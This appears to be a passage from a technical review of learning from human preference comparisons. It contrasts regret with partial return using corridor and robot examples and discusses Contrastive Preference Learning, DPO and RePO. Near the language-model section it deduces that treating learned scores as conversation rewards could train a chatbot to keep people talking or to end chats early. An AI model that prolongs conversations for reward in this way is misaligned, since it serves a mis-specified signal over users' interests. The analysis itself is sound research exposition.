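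Clips that run past the end of the task determine the constant under partial return, and they reduce the problem here too. Suppose the reward after the end is fixed at 0, and a two-step clip exits on its first step and stays at the exit for its second. Its total is c, while a clip of two rightward steps inside the corridor totals 2c. Neither clip contains a mistake, so a person who judges by regret picks each half the time. The fitted totals must then be equal, so c must be 0.

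In 30 random grids, adding such clips moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. According to the paper's text, agents that planned with the scores as rewards did poorly without these clips, while agents that took the highest-scoring action didn't need them. Two figure captions instead report the significant improvement for agents that took the highest-scoring action. The text agrees with the theory, so the captions probably have the labels swapped.

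A more direct fix is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there. This removed every difference between the two methods in the 90 small grids, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because people may have judged by partial return. In the corridor, the learner would learn from such people's comparisons that moving in either direction has a reward of −1. Subtracting the highest score would turn every reward into 0, and the agent would gain nothing by leaving.

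They conclude that the wrong assumption is not ruinous on average, which may be why training with partial return has worked so well despite describing people poorly. They also warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from finishing often remains, even with the extra clips. Every comparison in these experiments came from a program that followed regret exactly. People who give the starting point only half its weight, as the delivery subjects seemed to, would add errors that the experiments don't cover. Even the exact advantages can fail when an agent is in a new layout, as they did in the mirrored corridor.

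### Learning the policy without a reward

If people do judge by regret, a learner doesn't need to turn the fitted scores into rewards and then plan with them. *Contrastive Preference Learning* skips both steps and fits a policy directly to the comparisons.

The method borrows a fact from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. A number α sets the size of the bonus. Under the best policy in this setting, the probability of each action is

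π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α), and therefore A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).

The learner can put this expression into the regret model in place of the advantage. Writing σ⁺ for the chosen segment and σ⁻ for the rejected one, it looks for the policy π that minimizes the average of

loss = −log logistic(α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over σ⁺ − α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over σ⁻).

Training makes the actions in chosen segments more probable relative to those in rejected ones. It needs no reward function, estimate of future value or trial and error. It also determines the constant that caused the problem with loops. The probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the learner can't raise all their scores together. The scores of any policy it learns are valid optimal advantages for some reward.

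With unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret, the method provably recovers the best policy. But "regret" here includes the bonus for unpredictability, and nobody has shown that people care about that. The bonus makes little difference in the corridor. With α = 1, a policy that steps right with probability 0.88 in cells 1 to 4 has scores of −0.13 for right and −2.13 for left, which gives the required gap of 2. In cell 0 the only move has probability 1 and a score of 0. The walks 0→1→2 and 1→2→3 are both faultless, but the first scores 0.13 more, so the model predicts that people will choose it with probability 0.53, compared with 0.5 without the bonus.

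Limited data causes a more serious problem, because many policies can fit it equally well. Suppose a state has three actions and people have compared only the first two, choosing each half the time. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these choices as well as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. One remedy is to multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the first policy has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43, so the learner favours the first, which takes only actions that people have compared.

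The method was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled 64-step segments by regret, estimated using an agent that had mastered the task. The main comparison method assumed partial return, learned a reward from the same labels and then trained an agent on it. By the argument above, that reward was an estimate of the advantage, so the experiment also tested the first mismatch on a larger scale.

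| Input to the learner | Comparisons | Result of contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and other numbers | One for every two segments | Beat earlier methods on 5 of 6 tasks |
| Images | Every pair of 2,500 segments | Beat the partial-return learner on 4 of 6 tasks and tied on one |
| Images | One for every two segments | About equal on most tasks |

With images, the method also used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

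These results do not isolate the effect of assuming partial return. The rival would have done just as well with exact advantages, and the two learners differ in much more than their preference model. Some of the gap came from fitting the reward. On one door-opening task, the rival's reward model fitted the labels almost perfectly when each segment appeared in 2 comparisons but had a loss of 0.16 when each appeared in 16. The researchers had tuned every method on the smaller dataset and kept those settings for the larger one.

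The method assumes that the learner knows the person's discount factor, which the researchers admit would be hard to communicate. It also needs a lot of computer memory for long segments. Because the method doesn't learn a reward, the learner has none to plan with if the exit moves, and people have to compare clips again. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a variant of the loss that compares each action's probability with its probability under a reference policy.

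### People judge by regret, the learner fits a reward with memory

The errors caused by this mismatch are derived here from the formulas, not measured. The comparison of Preference Transformer with contrastive preference learning on human labels can't be used to measure them because, as *Contrastive Preference Learning* notes, one person produced at least some of those labels with rules planned in advance, and such choices may not follow regret.

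In a single layout with a complete state, a model with memory can match regret without using its memory. It can also fit habits that the regret formula leaves out, such as neglect of the starting point. Assuming a model with memory is therefore safe for predicting choices in that layout, provided there is plenty of data.

The number of choices a learner needs grows quickly when scores can depend on history. The corridor's nine memoryless scores become 24 if each score can also depend on whether the previous step went left, went right or didn't exist. If the same clips are spread evenly over the 24 scores, each score is estimated from fewer than half as many steps, and the learner needs about 2.7 times as many choices to be equally precise. A neural network may need fewer choices because it shares information between scores, but it can also spread a mistake from one score to the others.

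More clips of the same kind may not help, because a history-dependent reward can compensate for information the learner lacks. When the learner pooled choices from the original and mirrored corridors without knowing where the exit was, a penalty of 2 for turning back predicted those choices as well as any model could. None of the pairs included a clip in which turning back was right.

An agent trained on that penalty can go wrong even in the original corridor. Suppose it has just stepped left from cell 3 to cell 2, and γ = 0.9. If it turns round now, the penalty is 2. If it walks on to the wall and turns there, the discounted penalty is only 1.62, because it comes two steps later. So the agent goes to the wall first and takes seven steps to reach the exit instead of three.

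A new layout can make the waste much larger. Suppose the corridor is bent into a ring of 20 cells with the exit at cell 0, and the agent has just stepped from cell 1 to cell 2. Turning back takes two steps and gives a total learned reward of −2. Going round takes 18 steps and gives a total of 0, so the agent goes round. The people whose choices produced this reward disliked every step equally and would have turned back. A regret learner that had found their reward of −1 per step would recalculate the values for the ring and also turn back.

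Adding the exit's position to the state and including clips in which turning back is the best move would rule out a general penalty for turning. The memory model could still learn a separate advantage for each exit in the training clips, and it would then have no basis for evaluating a new layout.

### The reward has memory, the learner assumes regret on the current state

Suppose a household robot should wash its gripper at the sink before it serves food at the table. The sink is one step to the left of the hall and the table is one step to the right. Each step gives a reward of −1. Reaching the table ends the task, and adds 10 if the robot has already been to the sink. From the hall, the best plan is to visit the sink, come back and go to the table, for a total reward of 7. Going straight to the table gives −1.

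The learner's state contains only the robot's location, so the learner has one score for going left from the hall and one for going right, even though left is correct before the wash and right is correct after it.

People compare two kinds of pairs in equal numbers. In one, both clips begin in the hall at the start of the task, and one robot goes to the sink while the other goes to the table. In the other, both robots visit the sink and return to the hall, and then one goes back to the sink while the other goes to the table. This is what the learner concludes from two kinds of judge (again derived, not measured):

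| Judge | P(sink preferred), start of task | P(sink preferred), after washing | Learned score for left minus right | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, with the wash remembered | 0.9997 | 0.12 | +0.24 | Walks between hall and sink forever |
| Sum of history-dependent rewards | 0.5 | 0.00005 | −1.10 | Goes straight to the table without washing |

The first judge answers every comparison sensibly, but the robot trained on those answers never serves the food, and more data doesn't fix this. If a larger share of the comparisons comes from after the wash, the learned difference becomes negative and the robot skips the sink instead.

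The fault lies in the policy as much as in the scores. No policy that sees only the location can wash once and then serve. One that chooses at random in the hall does a little better. If it heads for the table with probability q, its average total is

10(1 − q) − 1 − 2(1 − q)/q,

which is at most about 2.1, compared with 7 for a robot that remembers whether it has washed.

This failure is at least visible in the data. With the first judge, the learner's log loss is 0.69, no better than guessing, while a model with a memory of the wash reaches 0.18. A team would notice the failure if it checked the learner's predictions on held-out choices, but might miss it if it checked only whether training had finished.

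Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has washed fixes the problem with the first judge. The second judge doesn't look ahead, so even with the extra bit, its choices at the start of the task show no preference between sink and table. A learner that assumes regret infers that both are equally good, so it has no reason to send the robot to wash.

Contrastive preference learning has the same limit whenever its policy depends only on the current state. In its robot-arm experiments, the learner could see each task's randomly placed goal, which earlier work had hidden. This removed one source of trouble.

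### Language models

When people compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt, each segment is usually a single step whose action is the entire answer. The model writes the answer piece by piece, but the person doesn't respond in between. The state includes the earlier conversation, so a preference about what came before is already Markov. The missing-wash problem can arise only from something outside the model's input, such as a previous conversation or a passage cut for length.

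Partial return and regret make identical predictions when people compare two answers to the same prompt, each answer is a single step, and the task ends after it. *Contrastive Preference Learning* shows that the advantage of each answer is then its reward minus the value of the prompt. That value is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the preference model behind direct preference optimization (DPO).

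Partial return and regret can favor different responses when a conversation continues. Suppose a request is ambiguous, and the chatbot can either guess what the user means or ask. A guess may help a little right away, while a question helps only in the next turn. Someone who judges by partial return would prefer the guess, but someone who judges by regret would prefer the question if it leads to a better conversation.

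Knox and colleagues use this difference to reinterpret how developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems. The developers treated the learned scores as rewards but trained the model to maximize the score of each answer separately, as if the discount factor were 0. That is hard to justify in a conversation with several turns if the scores are rewards. The same training procedure is correct if the scores are advantages, because an advantage already accounts for future turns and the best answer is the one with the highest advantage.

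It would matter to a developer who used the same scores as rewards over a whole conversation. If the best answer at each turn scored above 0 on average, extra turns would raise the total, and training would encourage the chatbot to keep people talking. If it scored below 0, training would encourage the chatbot to end conversations early. This is a deduction from the corridor's problem with loops. Knox and colleagues recommend learning the reward under the regret model instead, but concede that this is difficult for such complex tasks because the optimal advantage must be approximated again each time training changes the reward.

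In June 2026, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* tested a regret-based loss called RePO. Its regret, like Cho and colleagues' version, measures how badly the policy that produced the behaviour would go on to perform. RePO keeps DPO's score, which compares an answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under a reference model. It adds a term for how far the model that wrote the answer departs from the trained model in the steps that follow.

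The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used about 16,000 pairs of answers graded by GPT-5-mini for general requests, and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions for mathematics. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from answers marked as good or bad and weighs losses differently from gains. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers, and GSM8K and MATH measure the percentage of problems solved.

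| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO clearly beats DPO here, but KTO, which doesn't use regret, does about as well or better. With the larger model, KTO beat RePO on all five mathematics tests, and did so again when the researchers averaged over five random seeds. RePO's lead over DPO may come partly from tuning, because in the mathematics experiments the researchers searched for good settings only for RePO and its variant, and trained them with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods.

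Another experiment tested whether RePO already favours complete solutions. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) from correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution was better than the cut one. With these pairs, the smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 72.6 to 77.7 with DPO and fell from 80.5 to 80.3 with RePO. They conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for complete solutions, which DPO has to learn from extra data. But in the main results, DPO scored 77.3 on the same test without the extra pairs, only 0.4 points lower than with them. The larger model shows a similar discrepancy (85.2 in this experiment, 87.9 in the main results).

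None of these labels came from people, so the scores can't show that human judgements of text follow regret. The pairs in the main experiments also couldn't distinguish regret from partial return. Each pair contained complete answers to the same prompt, and text generation has no random transitions, so the two models agree on every pair under Knox and colleagues' definition. The pairs with a cut solution could distinguish the models, but the researchers labelled those by a fixed rule.
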